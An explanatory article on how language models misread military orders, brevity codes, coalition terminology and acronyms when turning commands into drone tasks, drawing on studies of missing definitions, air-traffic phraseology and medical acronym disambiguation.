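# How language models misread military jargon, brevity codes and coalition languages

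## What language do military orders use, and how does a model turn an order into a task?

A military order gives a person or unit a job and normally sets its object, place, time and limits. Giving such a job is called tasking. Orders use many abbreviations, code words and ordinary words with narrow official meanings. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Armed forces have begun testing these models to turn a commander's typed or spoken orders into instructions for drones or other machines. A model that misreads one word can prepare or start a task that nobody wanted.

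Here is an invented order to the crew of a small reconnaissance drone:

> Kestrel 2, from the Bakery, screen the TF's north flank until 0530. Report BINGO.

Kestrel 2 is a call sign, the name the drone and its crew use on this radio net. The Bakery is a ruined house on a ridge. Soldiers of this one battalion named it after an oven they found inside, and the name isn't on any printed map. In US Army doctrine, to screen a larger force is to watch for the enemy and give that force early warning. TF stands for task force, a temporary grouping of units under one commander, and the north flank is its northern side. 0530 is 5:30 in the morning, in the time zone set by the written plan for the operation. BINGO is a brevity word, a short word with one fixed meaning on tactical radio. It means the aircraft has reached the prearranged fuel level at which it must head home. For a small drone, that means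 battery charge.

So the crew should send the drone to the ruined house, watch the ground north of the task force until 05:30, warn of anyone approaching, and report when the battery falls to the agreed level.

### Where the meanings are kept

The unfamiliar words in that order fall into four kinds, and what separates them is where somebody wrote the meaning down.

| Kind | In the order | Where its meaning stands | Could a model have learned it in training? |
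|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym | TF | A public dictionary | Yes, along with everything else the letters stand for |
| Brevity word | BINGO | A published code list | Yes, though the everyday word is far more common |
| Doctrinal term | screen | Official manuals | Yes, with the same handicap |
| Unit shorthand | the Bakery, Kestrel 2 | The unit's own papers and habits | No |

The categories in the table overlap a little. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms*, which sets standard terminology for the US forces, lists both abbreviations and doctrinal terms, and an acronym that one battalion coins for itself belongs in the same category as the Bakery. The table's last column matters most here because a model learns word meanings from its training text. If a meaning exists only in a battalion's files or its soldiers' heads, training on public text won't supply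 it. Someone has to give the model that meaning when it is used, in a list of place names or a copy of the plan.

A model may not learn a military definition well even if it has been published. Elena Wicker, who studies the history of American military dictionaries, gives the example of "lethality" in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. US doctrine codified the word in October 2022 as "capability and capacity to destroy", while everyday English ties it to causing death. A model's training text contains the everyday sense far more often than the official one, which appears only in text written since the definition. Wicker also describes the jargon of the Air Force, Army, Navy and Marine Corps as mutually distinct, with further dialects for each occupation inside a service. Soldiers learn each dialect as they move from post to post, but a model has to work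 out from the text of an order which one its writer was using.

### Why armies write like this

Military orders use jargon mostly because it speeds communication among people who share a trade, but Wicker points out that the same words shut outsiders out. Brevity words save air time and hide nothing, so armies can publish them. But units deliberately change their tactical call signs at intervals to frustrate anyone listening in, which also makes it harder for software to know which unit "Kestrel 2" is on a given day.

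Americans were complaining about military jargon by 1786, when Benjamin Rush, a physician and signer of the Declaration of Independence, said that one needed a military dictionary to follow a conversation with officers. William Duane's *A military dictionary* was published in Philadelphia in 1810, and Wicker dates the start of privately compiled American military dictionaries to that year.

She counts the War Department's *Dictionary of United States Army Terms* (1944) as the first official one. It may not have been, since Cynthia Barnhart's *The Very First Barnhart Dictionary* (2018) mentions an earlier army dictionary finished near the end of the First World War, without saying who issued it. The army needed the 1944 book because it was drafting thousands of civilians who did not know its language, and many of their officers knew little more of it. Clarence Barnhart, an editor of school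 dictionaries, and a largely civilian staff went through manuals and directives and cut a preliminary list of 21,000 terms to 7,000. They left out common words unless the army gave them a special meaning. They also printed about 520 "unauthorized" abbreviations, which were already in use but had not yet appeared in any manual.

By Wicker's count, the Army now has an eighth as many official terms as it had in 1944, while the codified vocabulary shared by all the services grew 700 percent between 1948 and the early 2000s. Into the 1990s, an Army field manual told staff officers not to use jargon. The current one tells them to use doctrinally correct terms, so an officer who follows it will write "screen" deliberately, in its doctrinal sense.

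### From order to tool call

Suppose the crew's control software includes a language model, and someone types in the Kestrel order. A spoken order would first go through speech recognition, which adds its own errors, and then follow the same path. The steps below are the general ones for any language model that operates other software.

The control software first surrounds the order with standing instructions, a description of the available commands, and perhaps a list of place names and the current positions of friendly forces. All of this text, including the order, is the model's context.

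A program called a tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually make one token each. Rarer strings break up, so BINGO in capitals may become two or three tokens where "bingo" would be one. Joining the tokens restores the original string, but the cuts depend on how often strings occur in general text, not on what they mean to a pilot.

The model then interprets the order by converting each token into a list of numbers, which successive layers adjust according to the tokens around it. "Screen" therefore ends up with different numbers beside "flank" than beside "brightness". The model doesn't look anything up unless its designers have given it a glossary and a way to search it. It uses whichever meaning the training text and the context together make most likely. Users can't see which meaning that is unless the designers make the model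 state it, for example by writing "I take 'screen' to mean early warning".

Then the model writes a tool call, a structured command for other software to execute. It writes one token at a time. For a context x and an output made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole output is

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each token depends on the context and on everything the model has already written. If the name of the command comes first and the model picks the wrong command, it will go on to fill in the remaining fields to suit that command. For the Kestrel order the fields might look like this:

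| Field | Words in the order | What the model has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Action | screen | The one command, among those available, that means "observe and warn" |
| Object | the TF's north flank | A sector of ground, worked out from where the task force is now |
| Place | from the Bakery | Map coordinates |
| Time | until 0530 | An end time with a date and a time zone |
| Limits | Report BINGO | A battery level that triggers a message |

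The order itself contains hardly any of the information in the right-hand column. It gives a time but no date. Everything else has to come from the model's training or from the context. If the context has no entry for the Bakery, the model should respond with a question, but it may instead produce plausible-looking coordinates.

Conventional software checks that the command exists, the coordinates are well formed and the end time is in the future. These checks cover only form, so a task that sends a drone to the wrong ridge passes them all. The system then either shows the task to a person for approval or sends it straight to the vehicle. When a person reviews the task, whether a misread word gets through depends a great deal on what they see.

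### What armed forces use in 2026

American forces already use AI widely, but most of the publicly known fielded uses don't involve interpreting orders. The best-known system is Maven Smart System, command-and-control software for which Palantir is the lead integrator. It combines sensor and intelligence feeds so that users can identify targets and weigh responses, and it is used across the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, according to *Cameron Stanley*, ExecutiveGov's September profile of the Pentagon's chief AI officer. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and 13,000 within a month. Those figures show how fast such software can spread through real operations, but they aren't evidence about how models handle language, because the account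 doesn't describe a model interpreting a commander's words and tasking a vehicle.

Military personnel use text models daily for staff work, and can reach models from Google, OpenAI and xAI through a portal called GenAI.mil. An Army captain quoted in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* said his team had built an agent for spot reports, which are short accounts of something just observed. He said it cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, but gave no error rate. A badly worded report is also easier to correct than an error that sends a drone to the wrong place.

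As far as the public record shows, tasking machines by language is still at the trial stage. The main effort is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a contest worth up to $100 million that the Pentagon opened on 13 January 2026. Its aim is software that lets people direct many uncrewed vehicles at once by voice, text or touch. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which are close to the fields in a tool call.

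The Pentagon's own sample orders are less plain than that. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), the guidance for bidders includes putting craft "in echelon left" (a diagonal formation) and holding position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Like the Bakery, Line Bravo is a name whose location is defined only in one operation's plan. Another official example, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", uses an acronym for unmanned surface vessels and the word "pods", which someone must define locally before anyone can tell which boats should move. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*, a trade article, also seems to expect officers to use jargon with machines. It imagines a watch officer telling uncrewed craft to "Commence BDA" (battle damage assessment).

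The guidance also requires the software to work with intermittent communications, and warns that it may eventually have to run without any network connection. Under these conditions, a model cannot always ask the commander what Line Bravo is.

Two of the winning bids included an open OpenAI model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources and a bid document. The model would translate commanders' spoken commands into digital instructions, but would not fly the swarm or choose targets. SpaceX and xAI are also competing and would reportedly work on the whole project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should be confined to translation. That may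 be a sensible limit on weapons decisions, but it does not prevent misreading, because translation is the step that turns "the Bakery" into coordinates.

Ten months on, the contest had produced no public results. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) cites a departmental statement of 19 November that the programme had "advanced" and that results would follow when it was complete. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested entries live and looked at operator workload. Neither article reports how often an entry misunderstood an order.

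### Orders in a coalition

All of these programmes are American, and their sample orders are in English, but many real operations involve several countries and languages. A coalition is a group of states whose forces act together for a particular purpose, often a single operation, whereas an alliance such as NATO is a standing arrangement. Language affects a coalition in three ways.

A coalition headquarters needs a shared working language, today usually English, and many of the officers who write in it learned it at school. Below headquarters, each national contingent commands its soldiers in its own language. An interpreter, a bilingual officer or a machine has to translate between the two.

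The Kestrel order could pass through all three. A Danish staff officer writes it in English. The drone crew is Estonian, so its commander repeats the order in Estonian, perhaps leaving TF and BINGO as they are and finding an Estonian word for "screen". If the control software accepts Estonian, the model receives a mixed-language order, and Estonian has far less training text than English. If the software accepts only English, the order has to be translated back, and "screen" may become "cover" or "shield".

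Armies have long used word lists to manage this. Duane's dictionary of 1810 included the French terms of the art of war, and one stated aim of the current DOD Dictionary is better understanding between the United States and its allies. But the DOD Dictionary records American usage, and an Estonian officer who writes "screen" in faultless English may be using his own army's definition.

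## Why do models misread brevity words that look like ordinary English?

Brevity words that look like plain English are probably the most likely to mislead a language model. BINGO, ATTACK and WATCHING are on the current American list, and each also has an everyday meaning. If nothing in the order points to the official meaning, the model tends to use the everyday one. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) measures how often this happens with invented business jargon and commercial contracts. It does not cover military text, so the size of the problem in real orders has to be inferred.

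### How a brevity list works

The current American list of brevity words is *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), which writes shared procedures for the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force. Each entry gives a word, its definition and sometimes a slot for a number, place or direction. ANGELS, for example, is the height of a friendly aircraft in thousands of feet, so "ANGELS 15" means 15,000 feet. The words apply in typed chat as well as on the radio, so they will appear even in a text-only model's input. The book also has a separate chapter of abbreviations used only in chat.

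Most brevity words have a single meaning, but some have several. Tags in square brackets show which kind of operation a meaning belongs to, such as [A/A] for air-to-air and [MAR] for ship-to-ship. BLACKOUT, which ALSSA added in 2025, is an instruction to an aircraft to turn off all its external lights, but between ships it means that a radar is too saturated to search properly. A model that knows both definitions still has to work out which setting applies. Some words have more than one meaning even within one setting. In air-to-air work, AZIMUTH can be a label for two groups of aircraft separated sideways, or it can mean the direction to a threat.

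The list also changes. ALSSA published the first edition in April 1997 and has published twelve more since, and a working group met in May 2026 as the next revision began. The 2025 edition added 22 entries, dropped one (HUSH) and changed or clarified 26. Many of the new entries are everyday words, including MATE, TIGER, WAVE, SPREAD and WATCHING. The list leaves out codes that only one service uses, and some words aren't defined in any public source.

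### Six words with two readings

The mix-ups in this table are illustrations worked out from the definitions. They aren't recorded incidents.

| Word | Everyday reading | Official American meaning | What a mix-up could do | Differs from NATO? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WINCHESTER | An English city, or a make of rifle | No ordnance remaining | Software gives an armed task to an aircraft with nothing left to fire | Not noted |
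| BINGO | A game, or a cry of success | The prebriefed fuel state needed for recovery | Software takes a low-fuel report for news of a find and keeps the drone where it is | Yes |
| FOX ONE | An animal, or a unit called Fox 1 | Launch, real or simulated, of a semi-active radar-guided missile | Software logs a new unit and doesn't steer other aircraft clear | Not noted |
| WEAPONS FREE | Without weapons | Units may fire at targets not identified as friendly | Software treats the loosest firing rule as a disarmed area | Yes |
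| WEAPONS TIGHT | Weapons are in short supply | Units may fire only at targets positively identified as hostile | Software arranges a resupply and leaves an earlier, looser rule in force | Yes |
| ATTACK | An order to attack | A report that aircraft have committed to striking a ground target | Software turns a report into an order | Yes |

WEAPONS FREE is the most worrying of the six because its everyday reading is close to the opposite of its official one. In everyday English, a "weapons-free zone" is a place where nobody may carry a weapon. A wrong reading of ATTACK looks reasonable because both readings are about attacking, and they differ only in whether the speaker is describing an attack or ordering one. ALSSA says not to use ATTACK in its brevity sense during close air support, which means air strikes near friendly troops.

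WATCHING, a less obvious example, suggests in ordinary English that a unit is only observing an aircraft. In the 2025 list, it means that a ground air-defence unit has accepted responsibility for a target that is still out of range and will engage once the target meets the criteria for firing. Software that read "Battery 2 watching" in the ordinary sense might treat the airspace as safe for a friendly drone.

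A model can also learn a military meaning that has gone out of date. The number after FOX gives the missile's type of guidance: one for semi-active radar, two for infrared and three for active radar. Before active radar missiles came into service, FOX THREE meant that a pilot was firing guns, and characters in the 1986 film *Top Gun* use it that way. A model's training text probably contains both meanings.

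### American and NATO meanings

NATO keeps its own list, *Joint Brevity Words*, known as APP-7. ALSSA compared the American words with the October 2023 edition and marked each meaning that differs from NATO's or isn't in the NATO list. Of the first 65 entries, from ABORT to BULLRING, 15 have at least one meaning that differs from NATO's, 22 others have at least one that isn't in the NATO list, and 28 are unmarked.

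The asterisk marks a difference from NATO usage, but the entries for BINGO, ATTACK and BULLDOG don't give NATO's wording. In American use, BULLDOG means a friendly anti-ship missile launched from a ship or submarine. Engineers who built a coalition system from the American list alone would know that an allied pilot might mean something else by BINGO, but they would need APP-7 to find out what.

The American brevity word for jamming communications is BUZZER, and the NATO word is CHATTER. Suppose the Estonian commander from the Kestrel example types "CHATTER north of the ridge", meaning that someone is jamming the radios there. The American list has no entry for CHATTER. In everyday English the word means a lot of talk, and intelligence analysts use it for intercepted enemy conversations. A model that chose the analysts' meaning would report busy enemy radio traffic where the radios may not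 be working at all.

A glossary search that accepted near matches might instead return CHATTERMARK from the American list, which tells everyone to begin the agreed procedures for working through jamming. The model would then read the Estonian's report as an instruction to change radio procedure. ALSSA sends its changes to NATO for possible adoption, so some of these differences between the lists may disappear, but each side revises its list on its own schedule.

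### Why the everyday meaning wins

Bayes' rule shows how the training text and the surrounding words combine to favour one meaning over another:

odds of the official meaning after reading the order = odds before reading it × how many times likelier those surrounding words are if the official meaning is the right one

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one use of "bingo" in every thousand refers to fuel, so the starting odds are about 1 to 1,000. In the order "Kestrel 2 is bingo, returning to base, land on the north pad", the surrounding words might be 10,000 times more likely if "bingo" refers to fuel than if it doesn't, which makes the odds 10 to 1 in favour of fuel. In the order "Report bingo", they might be only 50 times more likely, which makes the odds 1 to 20, or a probability of about 5%. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but training pushes it to behave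 roughly as if it did.

Brief orders are harder for models to interpret, and brevity words exist to make orders brief. "Weapons tight until 0530" makes sense both as a brevity code and as ordinary English. Capital letters would help, since ALSSA prints its codes in capitals, but a person typing quickly may not use them.

Writers leave out definitions that they assume readers already know. Wu and Xiao call this assumed shared knowledge common ground. Their example is a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. A separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under the contract, the distributor doesn't have to report a confusingly similar name that isn't in the exhibit. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, got this wrong when it was given the clause without the definition and right when it was given both. The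 clause contains no hint that the word has a narrow meaning, because its drafter expected readers to have seen the definition already.

An officer who writes "weapons tight" expects the crew to use the term's defined meaning, just as the drafter of a contract expects readers to use its definition of "trademarks". The contract's definition only narrows the everyday meaning, while some brevity words have nothing to do with their everyday meanings. A model might more easily notice that it has misread these words, since a reference to a board game would make no sense in a drone order. The everyday meanings of WEAPONS FREE and ATTACK are plausible in an order, so the model wouldn't have that clue.

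### What happened when the definitions were missing

Wu and Xiao wrote or collected four sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. Each question concerned one use of a term, and the right answer followed from the term's local definition. The first set used made-up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The others came from commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek's Flash model answered the questions first without the definition and then with it.

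The made-up vocabularies are the most useful part for brevity words, because Wu and Xiao controlled what kind of word each term was before they generated any text. Some were common words with a new meaning, much like BINGO. Others were invented words with no existing meaning. A third class kept its usual meaning and shows how often the models went wrong for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. Two models answered the same 456 questions without definitions, with these error rates:

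| Kind of word | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 156 | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 158 | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Word in its usual meaning | 142 | 4.2% | 14.8% |

Someone guessing at random would get 75% wrong, so both models did much better than chance even on redefined words. But Astra made nearly nine times as many errors on redefined words as on words used in their usual sense. It was one of the strongest models available in autumn 2026, so the problem isn't limited to weak or old models.

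The order of the rows is more informative than the exact rates. If unfamiliarity caused the errors, invented words should have caused the most, because they are the rarest in any training text. They caused fewer errors than the redefined words in both models. An invented word has no everyday meaning, so the model has to work from the surrounding text. If the same pattern holds in military language, an opaque code such as BRAA (the bearing, range, altitude and aspect of a target) should mislead a model less often than BINGO or WATCHING does. This prediction is tentative because the study didn't include any such codes.

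Question difficulty accounts for part of the error rate. Wu and Xiao gave a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the answer key and had it score how hard each question was. Its scores predicted DeepSeek's errors well, even on words used in their usual meaning, so some questions were hard regardless of vocabulary. When Wu and Xiao sorted contract questions into five bands by this score, GPT-5.6 Terra got 1.0% wrong in the easiest band and 52.3% in the hardest. An average error rate for brevity words could hide a similar spread, with models reading most words correctly and misreading a few half the time.

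### Asking again doesn't help much

One safeguard is to ask the model several times and take the most common answer, which works if errors are random slips. Wu and Xiao tested this with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 761 questions from the made-up vocabularies. The model's first answers, generated without randomness, were wrong on 229 questions. Wu and Xiao then drew ten more answers to each question with randomness switched on.

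On 93 of those 229 questions (41%), all ten new answers were the same wrong answer. Wu and Xiao call these stable errors. Taking the majority of the ten answers left 62% of the original errors uncorrected. The share was 65% for redefined common words and 43% for words in their usual meaning. On another 61 of the 229, all ten new answers were correct, though the first had been wrong. That is hard to explain by randomness alone and suggests the two runs differed in some other way, so the 41% figure is best taken as approximate.

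Asking a different model doesn't look like much of a safeguard either. DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 29%. The two models come from different companies but were trained on much the same public text, and they seem to misread brevity words as the same everyday meanings. Part of the overlap must also come from questions that are difficult for any model.

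The model's confidence also gave no useful warning of errors. Wu and Xiao tested whether DeepSeek was less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On redefined common words, disagreement among the ten answers scored 0.557 and the model's stated confidence scored 0.463. The second figure is below chance, but its range of uncertainty includes 0.5, which suggests that stated confidence carried no information.

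On this evidence, a tasking system that queries the commander only when the model reports low confidence would often not ask about the misread word. The voting test did not have the model write out its reasoning before each answer. A model that did so might notice more of its misreadings, but the study doesn't show whether it would.

Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that reports a confidence score with each answer, ranked its own errors on the made-up vocabularies better with definitions (0.815) than without them (0.643). The definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the improvement may not come from better self-assessment. Even so, its confidence was less useful without a definition, which is when a tasking system would need it.

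### What supplying the definition repairs

On the 761 made-up questions, giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the source's own definition raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%. The definition fixed 209 errors and turned 6 correct answers into wrong ones. A short explanation that another model drafted from the source raised accuracy to 95%.

Wu and Xiao also asked DeepSeek to explain each term from its own knowledge and then answer using that explanation. Accuracy barely changed, reaching 71%, because the explanations fixed 86 errors but caused 79 new ones. The model was restating the assumption that had misled it. This was bound to happen with the made-up vocabularies, since no training text contained the right meanings, but the model might well explain a published brevity word correctly.

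Some of the jump to 97% may come from word matching. When an answer option shares several words with the definition, a model can pick it without understanding much. Wu and Xiao found that, with the drafted explanations, a simple rule based on shared words would choose the right option in 69% of the 456 questions. But on the 180 questions where no option stood out by its shared words, the source definition still raised accuracy from 62% to 91%, which is strong evidence that the gain did not come only from word matching.

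On 1,500 questions about real contracts, the extracted definitions raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy only from 79% to 84%. They fixed 163 of its 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. On a separate set of 671 contract questions, the original contract wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%. Wu and Xiao built the two sets differently, which probably explains much of the gap. Each question in the larger set concerns one use of a term in a contract, and the answer may depend on more than the definition.

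A model sorted the 157 remaining errors by cause. It attributed 53 to a word's usual meaning overriding the definition provided, 39 to faulty questions, and 35 to missing links to other parts of the contract. These labels are only a rough guide because a model assigned them. In one case the authors reviewed, the answer depended on a redacted exhibit.

Brevity definitions often depend on information given elsewhere. ALSSA defines BINGO as the "prebriefed" fuel state needed for recovery, so the number is in the briefing for that flight. AS FRAGGED means that a unit will do exactly what was briefed or scheduled, so a reader without the briefing or schedule can't tell what the unit will do. For a battery-powered aircraft, a model given only the brevity list could correctly read "Report BINGO" as a message about battery charge and still invent the level that triggers the report.

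### How much of this applies to brevity words

The study shows that models fall back on everyday meanings, but its percentages don't transfer directly to military orders. All the questions were multiple choice. A real tasking model writes its own output, could ask the commander what a word means, and might be able to look it up. Wu and Xiao tested none of these conditions. Models might also make more errors when writing freely, since they wouldn't see the right answer among four options.

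The answer keys are another weak point because a model drafted them. Two other models checked 20 questions from each set against the sources. Both supported the key on 18 of the made-up questions, 13 of the contract questions, 5 from the cryptocurrency exchange and 3 from Reddit. One author reviewed 27 questions, chosen mostly because the checking models had disagreed, and judged 14 of them invalid or insufficiently supported. Removing those 14 barely changed the main results. The error rates for the three kinds of word come from the made-up set, which had the best-supported keys.

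The questions were also written to depend on a definition, so they don't show how often ordinary work does. When Wu and Xiao added definitions to two existing tests of contract reading, scores changed by 1.1 points at most. The exact meaning of a brevity word may matter just as little in many military messages. Misstating BINGO in a log entry is a nuisance, but in a field that triggers a drone's return it is a tasking error.

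One good reason to expect brevity words to fare better than the redefined words in the study is that strong models follow a new meaning when told what it is. Wu and Xiao used 1,244 questions, written by people for an earlier project, in which the prompt redefines a word. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%. When the redefinition was removed, both went back to the usual meaning about 98% of the time. So these models' difficulty is knowing that a special meaning exists.

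DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the stated meaning on only 63.0% of the same questions, so this doesn't hold for every model. Software that has to run without a network, as the Pentagon's drone contest may eventually require, might need a smaller model than Astra, and a smaller model may misread a word even when given its definition.

The second reason is that brevity lists are public. The US Army's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2020), an earlier edition of the ALSSA list, is on the open web and approved for unlimited distribution. A model has quite possibly trained on that edition, other editions, and enthusiasts' copies and explanations, whereas no model could have trained on Wu and Xiao's trading-desk vocabulary. Astra's real error rate for a well-known word such as BINGO in an order full of aviation terms is therefore probably well below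 36.5%.

That argument is weaker for newer and more ordinary-looking words. WATCHING has had its official meaning only since April 2025, and training on both the 2020 and 2025 editions exposes a model to two versions of the entries that changed. Even a model that can define every word on request may not apply the official meaning when reading a terse order, because the order lacks the hint, present in a request for a definition, that the word might be special.

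### The nearest test on coded radio language

Like military radio, civil air traffic control uses a fixed phraseology in which certain words have exact meanings. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could produce this phraseology but not whether they could interpret it, so its results are indirect evidence about misreading. Neither this study nor Wu and Xiao's was designed to test military brevity words.

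Ghazanfari and colleagues transcribed the radio exchanges of a small Cessna on a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. They fed the pilot's 36 messages, one at a time, to nine models that played the controller. They tried five sets of instructions, from a one-line role to a long list of rules, and gave the models a full transcript of another flight in half the runs. The conversation history contained either the model's own earlier replies or the real controller's. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 540 conversations and 19,440 replies.

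GPT-5.5, which wasn't among the nine, scored 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The models did well on sounding right and badly on being right:

| Quality | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Handling of call signs | about 4.1 |
| Conciseness | about 4.1 |
| Operational correctness | about 2.1 |

The best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored 4.24 for call signs and 2.86 for correctness. A human expert rescored 180 of the replies and gave them an average of 3.79 for correctness, compared with 2.89 from GPT-5.5. The expert also scored correctness lowest of the seven criteria. It is therefore uncertain how correct the replies are, but they do seem to be better in form than in content.

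In one of the two main kinds of error, models given the longest set of instructions often answered a pilot with only "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction. In one exchange, the model should have ended radar service and handed the pilot over to Hayward on frequency 120.2, but it replied "Roger." That reply became part of the conversation history and made another "Roger" more likely. When Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced the history with the real controller's words, the same model gave the right instruction. In American brevity usage, ROGER confirms only that a message was received and doesn't promise any action, so the conversation can sound normal even when the pilot isn't getting the needed instruction.

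The other kind of error was making up information. Real controllers read out wind and air-pressure values, and models that had seen them do so began to give such values too, but made up the numbers. When models saw the real controller's messages, their average score for avoiding invented content fell from 2.9 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. The real messages made the models' wording more authentic, but the added invented content made their replies more dangerous.

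Adding instructions didn't fix the problem. When the models had a sample transcript and worked from their own replies, their wording matched the real controller's less closely with the heaviest set of instructions (0.159 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the lightest (0.244). The sample transcript improved that match for eight of the nine models but made no clear difference to GPT-5.5's overall ratings. Imitating the style of coded speech seems much easier for a model than working out what the situation calls for.

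A confident reply in brevity words is not proof that a tasking model understood the order. The model can produce "Kestrel 2, copy, will report BINGO" by imitation while its tool call contains the wrong battery level, or none.

The models in this study had no access to the live traffic and weather information a controller needs, so some of their wrong instructions came from missing facts rather than from problems with language. All the results also come from one flight. GPT-5.5 scored only the replies that most resembled the real controller's, which makes the models look better than they are. The human expert could see GPT-5.5's scores while scoring, which probably increased their agreement. The nine models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all weaker than GPT-6 Astra.

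## How do models handle acronyms and a unit's own shorthand?

An acronym such as TF doesn't look like an ordinary English word, so a model is less likely to give it an everyday meaning, as it might with BINGO. The model still has to work out what the letters stand for, and it can get this wrong because they have several official expansions, because a civilian expansion is far more common than the military one, or because the expansion is used only inside one unit.

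*Official DOD Shortened Word Forms*, an unofficial web copy of the Pentagon's abbreviation list, expands AA as both "avenue of approach" (a route an attacking force could take to its objective) and "assessment agent" (an organisation that reviews a joint manual). "Watch the northern AA" can only sensibly mean the route. A2 and A-2 are harder to tell apart. The list defines A2 as "antiaccess" (keeping an enemy out of an area) and A-2 as an Air Force intelligence staff officer. But other Air Force staff posts, such as A1 and A4, appear in the list without hyphens, so an officer could easily write A2 for the intelligence post.

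A4 also shows how a model can choose a civilian meaning over a military one. On the official list, A4 is the Air Force's director of logistics, engineering and force protection, but most people know it as a paper size. "Two copies A4 by 0530" could mean two copies for the director or two copies on A4 paper.

In an invented case of unit shorthand, the battalion from the Kestrel example calls a farm building on its boundary the last red barn, and its soldiers type LRB. They all understand the order "Kestrel 2, hold at LRB until 0530," but no public text defines LRB in that sense, and no official list is likely to. Department of Defense policy lets each component use and publish its own terms. The Pentagon's Terminology Repository, which collects specialist terms that don't qualify for the DOD Dictionary, leaves out abbreviations and acronyms, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

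### How a model picks an expansion

As with brevity words, models tend to favor the meaning that appears most often in their training text. Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026) illustrate this with MS in *PLACID*, a test of small models on medical acronyms. If MS meant multiple sclerosis in 80 sentences out of 100, mitral stenosis in 15 and morphine sulfate in 5, a reader who always answered "multiple sclerosis" would score 80% but get every sentence about the other two wrong. They call a sentence "overshadowed" if its correct expansion isn't the most common one. In their larger set of 6,299 medical sentences, 613 were overshadowed. Always choosing each acronym's most common expansion in the set would therefore score about 90%, so a high average can hide failure on the sentences where the model needs context to find the right meaning.

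With enough surrounding text, a model can choose the right meaning of an acronym even if it tends to favor another. In German hospital notes, "VU" can mean *Voruntersuchung*, a preliminary assessment, or *Verkehrsunfall*, a traffic accident. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrongly chose the accident when the nearby text was little more than "compare VU no". People make similar mistakes. Aithal and colleagues cite a case in which a clinician read "CA", meant as "cancer", as "cardiac arrest" and began resuscitating the patient.

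How the tokeniser splits an acronym probably also affects how well the model interprets it. A rare acronym such as LRB may be split into "L" and "RB", which also appear in many unrelated strings, so the model has to rely more on the rest of the sentence. The model receives token numbers rather than letters, so it can get initials wrong. In one output that Aithal and colleagues printed, a medical model called MedGemma gave "pattern recognition" as a possible expansion of PT, though its initials are PR. Nobody tested whether the tokeniser caused that error.

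### Why the model guesses

Training text that explains an acronym nearly always expands it, and writers seldom say that they don't know what one means, so a model is more likely to produce an expansion than to admit ignorance. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know", but if that answer scores no better than a wrong one, the model will score higher on average by guessing. Acronyms are also easy to guess from similar ones. A model that has seen LRP, the US Army's abbreviation for logistics release point, could expand LRB as "logistics release base", and an officer skimming the output might not notice.

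*Golden-Retriever* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from Western Digital, which makes data storage devices. An engineer's question about memory chips contained PUC, which stands for "Peripheral Under Cell". The software searched company documents and passed the results to a language model, but still read PUC as "Process-Unit-Controller", which also sounds like chip engineering.

A model's stated confidence may not show that it is guessing. Aithal and colleagues asked their models for a confidence score with each expansion, and some gave scores as high as 98% to expansions that were completely wrong. The instructions asked for an expansion without mentioning the option to decline, although MedGemma did once answer that it couldn't determine what "SP" stood for.

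The drone needs coordinates for LRB, as it does for the Bakery, so even the correct expansion would be of little use. The words "hold at" show that LRB is a place, so a model has enough information to ask where it is. Expanding LRB to "logistics release base" does more harm than leaving the letters alone, because the software might then look up the nearest supply point and send the drone there.

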